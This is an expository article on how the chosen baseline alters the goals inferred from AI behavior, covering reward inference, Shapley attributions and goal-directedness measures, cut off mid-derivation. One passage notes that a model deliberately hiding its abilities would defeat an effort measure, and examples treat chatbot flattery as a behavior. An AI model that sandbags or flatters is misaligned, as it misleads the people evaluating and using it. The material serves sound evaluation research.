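# How the comparison baseline changes the goals an AI system appears to have

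## What it means to explain behavior against a baseline

People usually have to infer an AI system's goals from its behavior, and they usually do so by comparing that behavior with a baseline. A chess program seems to be trying to win if it wins far more games than random play would. A chatbot seems to be trying to please its users if it praises them more often than last year's version did. If the observer chooses a different baseline, the same behavior can suggest a different goal.

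The *target* is the model, agent or policy whose behavior someone wants to explain. The *baseline* is whatever they compare it with, such as random behavior, a weaker agent, an earlier version or a competitor's product. An *apparent goal* is the goal that an explanation attributes to the target, relative to a given baseline. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this rather than that?", where the baseline is the "that". Philosophers and researchers in explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people) call the baseline a *foil*.

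### Facts and foils

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts from a famine in India. A peasant explains it by the drought, and a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. They can agree on all the facts, because the peasant is comparing that year with other years, when there was rain and no famine, and the official is comparing India with other countries. Whether a cause explains an event can depend on the foil, which is the case the event is compared with.

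*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this work to AI researchers in a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. Miller uses Lipton's terms, calling what happened the *fact* and what did not happen the *foil*. People often leave the foil out. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Miller, following Lipton, points out that using "not opening the door" as the foil doesn't help, because the answer would have to list every cause of the event, which is more than the asker wants.

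Lipton holds, roughly, that someone explaining a fact against a foil should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Suppose Smith contracted paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. It doesn't explain the contrast if both men had it, even though it is still a cause of Smith's illness. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, which requires only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects using Lewis's own example, a visit to Monash University rather than Oxford. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass his test, because it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it couldn't explain why he went to one rather than the other.

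The comparison also has to be sensible. In a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton requires that fact and foil have "a largely similar history", so that the differences stand out. Lipton likens this to a controlled experiment. The ideal comparison for Smith would be Smith without the disease, and Jones is only the best available substitute. AI researchers can sometimes get closer to the ideal than doctors, by training the same model twice and leaving one ingredient out of one run. Often they don't or can't do this. Two companies' chatbots differ in their data, their size and nearly every step of their training, so comparing them involves all of these differences at once. Lipton says the account leaves open what to say when there are several differences, some of which push in opposite directions.

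According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't think every "why" has a hidden "rather than". In their view, some "why" questions are about plain facts, are typically asked out of curiosity, and call for a full causal explanation. They may well be right about "why" questions in general, but the dispute matters less for goals inferred from behavior, because the standard mathematics contains a baseline even if nobody names it.

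### Another action, another model, another prompt

Van Bouwel and Weber also sort contrastive questions by whether the contrast is between two properties of one object, two different objects, or one object at two different times. A similar division applies to AI systems. Suppose a chatbot praises a weak essay and somebody asks why.

Someone who asks why a chatbot praised a user's essay may want to know why it didn't criticize the essay instead. The baseline is then another action open to the same model, and the answer might be that human raters preferred kind replies during training. Or they may want to know why this chatbot praised the essay when a rival company's chatbot criticized it, which makes the baseline another model. If the rival used similar raters, the raters don't explain the difference, but the instructions that the first company gives its chatbot might. Or they may have noticed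 that the same chatbot was harsh yesterday, when the user presented the essay as a stranger's. Then the baseline is the same model under another prompt, and the answer is that today the user claimed to have written the essay.

When someone asks why something happened, people are fairly good at guessing which alternative the questioner has in mind. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a set of experiments on how people and language models interpret such questions, treats the guess as social reasoning, in which the explainer infers the likely alternative from what stands out once the outcome is known. People and models differed enough that the study suggests stating the alternative outright when asking a chatbot a why-question.

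### From behavior to a reward

Researchers write apparent goals as numbers so they can compare them precisely. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situations are prompts and the actions are possible replies. A *reward function* formally represents a goal by giving a score to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behavior and searches for a reward function that would account for it.

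The central quantity is the *log-ratio*: the logarithm of the target's probability for some behavior divided by the baseline's probability for it. It is zero when target and baseline are equally likely to do the thing. With natural logarithms it is about 0.69 when the target is twice as likely, and about −0.69 when it is half as likely. The reward that explains the target relative to the baseline is proportional to this number:

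reward(situation, action) = β × log(target probability / baseline probability) + c(situation)

The formula describes a policy that starts out identical to the baseline and then changes to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, which is the average log-ratio between the new policy and the baseline, taken over what the new policy does. The best policy gives each action the baseline's probability multiplied by e raised to the power (reward/β), then divided by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula above, where the constant c comes from the divisor. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) notes, in deriving the result for preference training, that the divisor does not vary with the reply, so it shifts all the scores for one prompt by the same amount and leaves the gaps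 between them unchanged. The number β scales the gaps without changing their order.

The target doesn't have to have been trained this way. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that any fine-tuned model can be paired with its pretrained original and treated as the solution to such a problem, with the log-ratio as its reward. They call the difference in log-probabilities the "behavior delta". In one of their examples, the user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small pretrained model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two possible cities. After fine-tuning, the small model answers only with cities, though it still can't reliably pick the correct one. The ratio of the two models' probabilities therefore rewards answering the question the user asked, but it contains no information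 about which city is correct, because fine-tuning did not change the model's ability to identify it.

The formula gives a reward for *every* pair of policies, provided the baseline has some chance of doing whatever the target does. That reward describes how the target differs from the baseline. So if a target appears to pursue a goal relative to a baseline, that alone is no evidence that anyone trained it to pursue that goal, or that anything inside it represents the goal.

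### Two baselines, one target

Suppose two people explain the same target, one using baseline A and the other using baseline B. Set β to 1 and ignore the constants. The first person's reward is log(target/A), the second's is log(target/B), and the gap between them is:

log(target / A) − log(target / B) = log(B / A)

The target cancels out, so the disagreement between the two explanations depends only on the baselines, A and B. Anyone with access to both could calculate it before the target existed.

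An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. A model can respond to a request with a short correct answer (probability 0.30), a long correct answer (0.45), flattery (0.20) or a refusal (0.05). Three people describe the model's goal, each using a different baseline. The first uses a uniform baseline, which gives each reply a probability of 0.25. The second uses the *base model*, which is the same language model after pretraining on text but before any training as an assistant. The third uses the previous release of the product.

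| Reply | Target | Base model | Previous release | Log-ratio, uniform baseline | Log-ratio, base model | Log-ratio, previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.18 | −0.29 | +0.69 |
| Long correct | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | +0.59 | +1.10 | 0.00 |
| Flattering | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.22 | +1.39 | −0.41 |
| Refusing | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −2.08 | −0.69 |

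The model seems to avoid flattery when compared with the uniform baseline or the previous release, but when compared with the base model it seems to seek flattery more than anything else. The scores against the base model and the previous release differ by 1.79 before rounding, which is the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.05, the previous release's rate of flattery divided by the base model's.

The rest of the ranking also changes with the baseline, except that refusal always comes last. The highest-scoring reply is the long correct answer under the uniform baseline, flattery under the base model, and the short correct answer under the previous release. Someone inferring the model's goals from these scores would conclude that it wants to be thorough in the first case, to please in the second, and to be brief in the third. Each conclusion would rest on correct arithmetic.

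The model gives the long correct answer 45% of the time, more often than any other response. That answer's log-ratio against the previous release is exactly zero, because the previous release gave it just as often. The explanation leaves out whatever the target and baseline share, however important it is. A product manager reading release notes probably wants it left out, but an auditor who has never seen either version wants it included.

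The plus and minus signs in the table depend on the convention that zero means "as often as the baseline", because the formula leaves a constant free for each situation. The gaps between replies don't depend on that convention, and they also change with the baseline. Flattery scores 0.4 below the short correct answer under the uniform baseline, 1.7 above it under the base model, and 1.1 below it under the previous release. The scores are log-ratios, so they measure proportional change. From the base model to the target, long correct answers rose by 30 percentage points and flattery by only 15, but flattery still scores higher because it quadrupled while long answers tripled. A change of a few percentage points in a rare behavior can therefore dominate this kind of explanation.

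### Leaving the baseline out

Looking at the target alone is still a choice of baseline, namely the uniform one.

For language models, Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the penalty for leaving a baseline with a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The implied reward is then a multiple of the logarithm of the target's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Dividing by a uniform baseline gives the same result, because that baseline has the same probability for every reply and so changes only the constant. In the four-reply example, adding log 4 (about 1.39) to the logarithm of each of the target's probabilities reproduces the uniform column. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same connection for agents in control tasks, where a fixed baseline that ignores the situation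 turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus plus a constant.

An explanation with no stated baseline therefore ranks behaviors by how common they are, so the target appears to want most whatever it does most often. This is crude but fairly harmless when there are only four possible replies. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) remarks that the case for a uniform policy is "less obvious" when there are many possible actions, and a language model has an enormous number. Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so compared with a policy that picks among them at random, any chatbot's most striking goal is to write in a human language.

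Reply length also causes problems. A language model builds a reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long replies are almost always improbable. When the baseline is another language model, much of this effect cancels because long replies are improbable for both. Without such a baseline, the effect stays in the score, and the target appears to prefer short replies. Çağatan and Akgün discuss the same problem in SimPO, a training method that uses raw log-probabilities and needs an explicit correction for length.

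A uniform baseline also depends on how someone counts the options. Splitting the flattering reply in the example into short flattery and long flattery, at 0.10 each, makes five replies, so the uniform baseline gives each one 0.20. The log-ratio for either kind of flattery is then −0.69, compared with −0.22 for the original flattering reply. The model appears to avoid flattery much more strongly, even though only the list of replies has changed.

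### A precedent from feature attribution

Researchers who explain single predictions ran into the same difficulty some years ago. *Feature attribution* divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, for instance how much of a loan applicant's score is due to income and how much to debt. A popular tool is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. For a prediction, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output.

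The difficulty is defining what it means for a feature to be absent. A model usually can't run with the income left blank, so the method fills the gap with a value from some other input, called a *reference*. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found that several well-known methods differ mainly in where they get their references, and that this choice has large effects. One of their toy models recommends an applicant to a moving company if and only if the applicant is male. For the same man, who can lift well, the credit for being male is 0.10 when the references come from the applicant pool, which is 90% men, and 0.50 when they come evenly from all possible inputs.

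Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a feature's credit. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and looked at a well-educated person to whom it gave a surprisingly low score. Averaged over the whole dataset, education received a credit of −0.01. Against one group of reference people, 28% of the sample, the credit was +0.08, and against another, about 2%, it was −0.47. Because they formed the groups by clustering the credits, the result proves that opposite signs can occur but is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary choice of reference would produce them. It also shows that a near-zero average can hide larger credits. Similarly, in their model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a tiny average credit but the largest credit of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

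The uniform reference did badly here as well. It attributed one person's low income score almost entirely to capital gains (−0.79). The person had no capital gains, but neither did more than 90% of the people in the data. A reference drawn evenly from all possible values almost always has some, and the explanation reflected that difference. Merrick and Taly conclude that references must be "consciously chosen" to fit the question. A rejected borrower presumably wants to know how the application differed from those the lender accepted. When Merrick and Taly restricted the references to accepted applications, the attributions to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rose from 0.00 to between 0.02 and 0.03. These are small relative to the score of 0.28, but with the usual average over all applicants, none of the three would have appeared to matter.

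Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) question the usual average further in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the common version, Shapley values explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output. But there may be no case that gets the average output, so it may not be what anyone who understands the situation would have expected. For example, the moving-company model has an average score of 0.9, but every applicant scores either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that choosing references carefully is enough, because filling gaps with values from other inputs can create combinations that never occur, and the model's output on those may have little to do with what it learned from real data.

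The Shapley value has a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only way to divide a payoff that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain that the theorem applies only once someone has defined the game, and that there are many ways to turn one prediction into a game. They warn that the choice of feature distribution changes the credits "not just in quantity, but also in quality". Similarly, the log-ratio is the right answer, up to a constant, once the baseline has been chosen, but the mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to choose.

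In *Rational Shapley Values*, Watson (2022) takes a position between the view that there is one correct explanation and the view that any explanation is as good as any other. Of three common reference distributions, Watson writes that "each is the right answer to a different question." Which question matters depends on who is asking and whether they plan to sue the lender, fix the model, or apply again next year. The same seems true of apparent goals, though the explainer then has to say which question the explanation answers.

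### Why behavior alone does not fix a reward

Even a carefully chosen baseline leaves some freedom in which reward function to attribute to a system, because many reward functions lead to the same behavior whatever the baseline. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every action makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains for agents with an entropy bonus, which is to say a uniform baseline. Such agents choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one, so their probabilities carry information about how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues suppose that the observer knows these probabilities perfectly, and also knows how the environment responds to each action. The rewards that fit are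 then all those of the form:

reward(s, a) = λ × log policy(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, λ is the weight on entropy, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function v gives how good it is to be in each situation, and it can be any function because the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. For example, with 10 situations and 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That leaves 10 numbers free, one value of v for each situation.

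An agent's behavior in one environment doesn't show whether it values something for itself or for what it leads to later. A robot that walks down a corridor to a charger may earn its reward only at the charger or a little with each step toward it, and the walk can look identical. The difference matters when the walls are moved, because two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior in another. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

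*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that replacing the entropy term with another suitable penalty also changes the reward inferred from the same observed policy. An agent that always takes its best action reveals even less about its reward, because the observer learns which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

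For a chatbot that gives a single reply, most of this freedom is harmless. Because nothing comes after the reply, v only adds a constant for each prompt, which doesn't change how replies compare. That constant cannot account for a change of baseline, because the term log(B/A) varies between replies unless A and B are the same policy. The two effects are harder to separate in tasks with many steps, where v can shift reward from one action to another. Part of the difference between the rewards inferred under two baselines may then be only a difference in how the same reward is spread over time.

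## A random agent as the baseline: measures of goal-directedness

Some researchers ask how strongly an AI system's behavior points toward any goal before asking which goal it has. They call this property *goal-directedness*, and they usually set the scale so that an agent acting at random scores zero. A random agent is a convenient baseline because it is easy to simulate and no one thinks it has goals. It is also very easy to outperform, which causes most of the problems with these measures.

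### Predicting better than chance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The observer proposes a utility function (a score for outcomes, used here as the reward function), works out how an agent pursuing it would behave, and checks how much better this predicts the system's actions than uniform guessing does.

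Agents pursuing the same goal can be more or less competent, so the prediction has an adjustable part. For a single decision, the imagined agent picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power (α × expected utility). At α = 0 it acts at random, and as α grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. (This α corresponds to 1/β in the earlier reward formula.) When there are many decisions, a similar rule also takes later utility into account. The observer uses whichever α predicts the target best:

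MEG = maximum over α of the average of [log(imagined agent's probability) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The average is over what the target actually does, added up over all its decisions. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The same quantity can be written as a difference between two KL divergences:

MEG = KL(target, uniform) − KL(target, best-fitting imagined agent)

The first term is the target's distance from random behavior, and the second is the part of that distance that the utility function does not explain. So a target that behaves very regularly can still score near zero if the proposed utility function is a bad guess.

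Suppose a policy faces one choice between two options and picks the better one 90% of the time. Some value of α makes the imagined agent behave the same way, so the second term is zero. The score is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats, out of a possible 0.693 for one such choice. If we replace uniform guessing with a policy that picks the better option 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or 0.037 nats, about a tenth as much. The second figure is only an illustration, because MacDermott and colleagues define MEG only against uniform guessing. The policy is the same in both calculations, but someone who saw only the second number would probably conclude that the policy had hardly any goal.

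### Working against the utility function

MEG does not show whether a system pursues a goal or avoids it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.693, the same as a mouse that always finds it. This happens because α can be negative, and an imagined agent with a negative α prefers whatever has the lowest utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves MEG unchanged.

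"Measuring Goal-Directedness" defends giving positive scores to policies that reliably do worse than random, on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance was an accident. That seems right, since a chess program that reliably loses to beginners must be choosing its moves with some care. But a positive score then doesn't show whether the program is trying to win or to lose. The paper also suggests a fix, which is to make the score negative whenever the policy earns less utility than random behavior would.

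The fix uses the random baseline a second time, so the sign of the score also depends on the baseline. A policy that picks the better option 70% of the time scores +0.082 against uniform guessing, so it appears to seek that option. Against a baseline policy that picks the better option 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.028 and the same rule would make the score negative, so the 70% policy would appear to avoid the option.

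### Easy goals and narrow goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it a square upward. It gets +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they widened the goal from one square to as many as four. For each width, they computed an optimal policy's MEG for the true reward and for the most predictive utility function they could find with a small neural network.

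| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The agent plays perfectly in every row, but its score for the true reward is much lower when the goal is wider than one square. More policies do well when the goal is wide, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This doesn't explain the small rise from three squares to four. The last column stays high because the policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so assuming the agent wants those squares predicts its path better than assuming it wants any of the goal squares. In the first row, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the true reward, which can happen because the search doesn't always find the best one.

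An agent built to reach any of four squares therefore appears to want the nearest ones in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise this as a general problem in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. A mouse running toward cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that a measure of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

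Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less damaging to MEG. They describe a maze with no cheese, and another where every route leads into the same black hole, so random behavior is also optimal. If the utility is the same whatever the mouse does, MEG is zero. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors tie for most goal-directed. This objection is mostly about wording. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and the mouse's behavior provides no such evidence when every action gives the same utility.

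In a second CliffWorld experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the agent act at random some of the time. MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 when the rate of random action was 10% to 0.2 at 50%, and it was below 0.01 at 70% and above. Even 2.4 is surprisingly low, given that the optimal policy for the one-square goal had scored 37.8. This is probably because random moves next to a cliff lose a lot of reward. The best-fitting imagined agent has to earn about as much reward as the target does, so it has to be careless, and a careless agent is a poor predictor of a policy that usually makes the best move. The neural network, which was free to choose another utility function, got 26.1 for the same policy. A low MEG for one reward can therefore result from the kind of mistakes an agent makes, even if it makes few of them.

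### Ability and effort

MEG is hard to apply to chatbots. If utility functions can score the text itself, any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the highest possible MEG, because some utility function rewards exactly those replies. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that computing MEG this way would not be very insightful.

A broader objection applies to every measure with a random baseline, which is that almost any competent behavior looks goal-directed next to randomness. A strong model making a half-hearted attempt will usually beat random behavior by more than a weak model doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make roughly this complaint about earlier work, which in their view often treats goal-directedness as task performance. They define it instead as a model's propensity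 to use the capabilities it has toward a given goal. Their formula keeps the random policy as a floor and adds a ceiling:

goal-directedness = (model's score − random score) / (capability ceiling − random score)

The ceiling is the score the model would get if it made full use of its measured capabilities. A result of 1 means the model reached the ceiling, 0 means it scored no better than chance, and a negative result means it scored worse than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers set the ceiling too low.

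If random behavior scores 20, the model 60 and the ceiling is 80, the result is 40/60, or 0.67. With a baseline that scores 50, it drops to 10/30, or 0.33. This substitution is only an illustration, since Everitt and colleagues always use a random policy. A stronger baseline can also change which of two models has the higher result. If a second, weaker model scores 45 and has a ceiling of 55, its result against random behavior is 0.71, higher than the first model's 0.67. Against a baseline that scores 40, its result is 0.33, while the first model's is 0.50.

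### Measuring effort with toy blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. There were four main tasks:

- *Information Gathering*: build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of about 10%.
- *Cognitive Effort*: given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
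- *Plan and Execute*: do the same, but also build the towers step by step. One action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia text appears 20% of the time.
- *Combined*: build the two towers without being told the heights.

To set the ceiling, the researchers tested each model on the parts of a task separately. For Information Gathering, they asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task, in which a player makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the full task as it did in the separate one.

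The simulated random player that sets the floor is only partly random, because it chooses two blocks by chance but always stacks them. With three blocks, such a tower is 15 centimeters high on average, and the best possible one is 16.25. If the ceiling were perfect play, a model that averages 16 would score 0.8. If the floor were instead set by a player that typed random text, it would be about zero, because that player would almost never build anything, and the same model would score 0.98.

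The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

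*GDM paper*, a short online comment on the study, puts those two models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and objects that the test is nearly saturated. If models already score near the maximum, the test can't show whether later ones are more goal-directed. All eight models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the environment's responses. The scores are therefore better evidence about the method than about today's systems.

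### Does the ceiling answer the objection?

On the Plan and Execute task, the measure seems to separate skill from effort. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a requested set of towers when that was all they had to do. They did no better than the others on the full task, so they got lower scores, a difference that would not have shown up if the models had only been compared with a random agent.

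Other checks support this conclusion. Models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. When the researchers led Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task, which suggests that a longer conversation wasn't the main cause of the lapses. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved when encouraged to "really go for it" and got worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well short of its ceiling.

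The ceiling is also measured from the model's behavior, which is a weakness. If a model makes little effort on the separate parts too, its ceiling will be too low and its score too high. In the earlier example, a measured ceiling of 65 instead of 80 would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.89. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible for stacking blocks, but it would fail for a model that deliberately hides its abilities. The method also works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, which excludes a lot of what people use chatbots for.

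A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity effectively. The ceiling is a second baseline, the same model working on an easier task. The comparison therefore finds a difference between the two situations, and it would take further evidence to attribute that difference to a lack of effort.

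### Perfect play as the comparison

In a newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square. They compared each move with those an optimal route would allow. The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. The researchers point out that capability confounds such tests, because a model that fails consistently may be pursuing the goal but unable to reach it.

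Arghal and colleagues also tested the model in mazes containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its few wrong moves, 75% went toward the key. Compared with a random walker, this model would seem to pursue only the goal square, but compared with perfect play, it also seems slightly drawn to keys. Arghal and colleagues don't report how many wrong moves would have gone toward the key by chance, so the 75% is hard to interpret. The detours still show how a demanding baseline can reveal a tendency too weak to notice against a random one.

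### Random goals instead of random actions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimization for some reward, without saying which. They imagine drawing whole policies by lottery. One lottery draws uniformly from all possible policies. Another draws a random reward function and then returns a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. The score is a ratio:

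G(policy) = P(policy | random reward, then optimize) / P(policy | uniform draw)

For example, in a world with two rooms, an agent can stay in its room or cross to the other one at each step. This makes four possible policies, and the uniform lottery gives each a probability of 1/4. The other lottery gives each room a random reward, and the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "Settle in the left room" and "settle in the right room" therefore each come up half the time and score 2. Always crossing and always staying in the starting room never come up, so both score 0.

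Xu and Rivera also describe a third lottery, which places reward in only a few situations. They expect it to produce more far-sighted policies, since the agent may have to travel a long way to reach the reward. In the two-room world, rewarding a single room again produces the two settling policies equally often. Dividing each policy's probability under the third lottery by its probability under the second, which serves as the baseline, gives both policies a score of 1. Both therefore look purposeful when compared with a random policy, but not when compared with other optimized policies.

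Xu and Rivera call the uniform draw "a very poor baseline" for highly coherent policies, partly because a classifier may separate the two groups so easily that nearly every score is extreme. They suggest comparing the lotteries in stages, multiplying the ratio of the third lottery to the second by the ratio of the second to the first.

Nobody can list every reward function, so a classifier is used to estimate the ratio. Given equal numbers of policies from two lotteries, if the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed one, the score is p/(1 − p). The method was tested on 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with 10 situations and 4 actions. The best clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it where it was, which optimized policies did less often. Policies that kept more places within reach also looked more optimized. The method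 worked best when one lottery produced random policies, which is the easiest comparison to pass. The features and classifiers tested were not good enough to tell the second lottery from the third, a comparison with no random policies.

Their test on a language model is further from the definition. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on math problems. Some copies learned from every token of the answers, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier using the models' internal activity could partly distinguish these groups, even on a second set of problems. The classifier detected how the researchers had trained the models, which is at best indirect evidence about goals.

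### Reflexes as the alternative

An earlier proposal replaces the random agent with a simple machine. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether a system is easier to describe as an *agent*, which pursues a goal, or as a *device*, which reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule. A stone falls along a curve, and physics predicts the curve better than "it wants to reach the ground" does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room warm" and "switch on when it's cold" are about equally simple. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

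P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The agent description averages over four goals, one for each balloon, and over different error rates. The device description averages over rules that determine the next move from the previous move and whatever is directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

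| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

A short reflex rule predicts wall-following so well that attributing a goal adds nothing, even though people are tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls". The result also depends on the observer's list of goals. On another path, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another. An agent description with a single fixed goal did worse than the device description (92.1 against 64.5), but one that allowed the goal to change did much better than either (30.3).

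For the random path, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. The probability is that high because the formula considers only two options, agent and device. Guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The roundabout path took 66 steps, for which uniform guessing would score 91.5. On that path, the agent description beats chance by 19.5 nats, but it beats the device description by only 11.5. The other 8 nats reflect patterns in the triangle's movement that a reflex also explains, and a random baseline would have counted them as evidence of a goal.

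## Imitators and reference policies as the baseline: rewards inferred in control tasks

Researchers who infer rewards for simulated robots often use as their baseline an agent that is learning to copy the target. They call this agent the *learner* and the target the *expert*. Unlike a random agent, which stays the same whatever the target, the learner changes as it trains. It starts out close to random and may end up indistinguishable from the expert, so the expert's apparent goal changes during a single training run.

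### Learning by fooling a classifier

*Adversarial imitation learning* takes its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images while another tries to spot them. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published the best-known early version, GAIL, in 2016, and many later methods build on it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, producing examples of situations and the actions it took in them.
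2. A classifier trains on these examples and on the expert's demonstrations, and learns to estimate the probability that an example came from the expert.
3. The learner receives a high reward for examples that the classifier attributes to the expert, and a low reward for the rest.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the learner's policy to earn more of this reward.

Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind computes a log-ratio. Take one action in one situation, and suppose it makes up a share q of the expert's examples and a share p of the learner's. Let D be the probability that the classifier gives to "expert". If it sees equally many examples from each source, standard training pushes D toward the value that maximizes:

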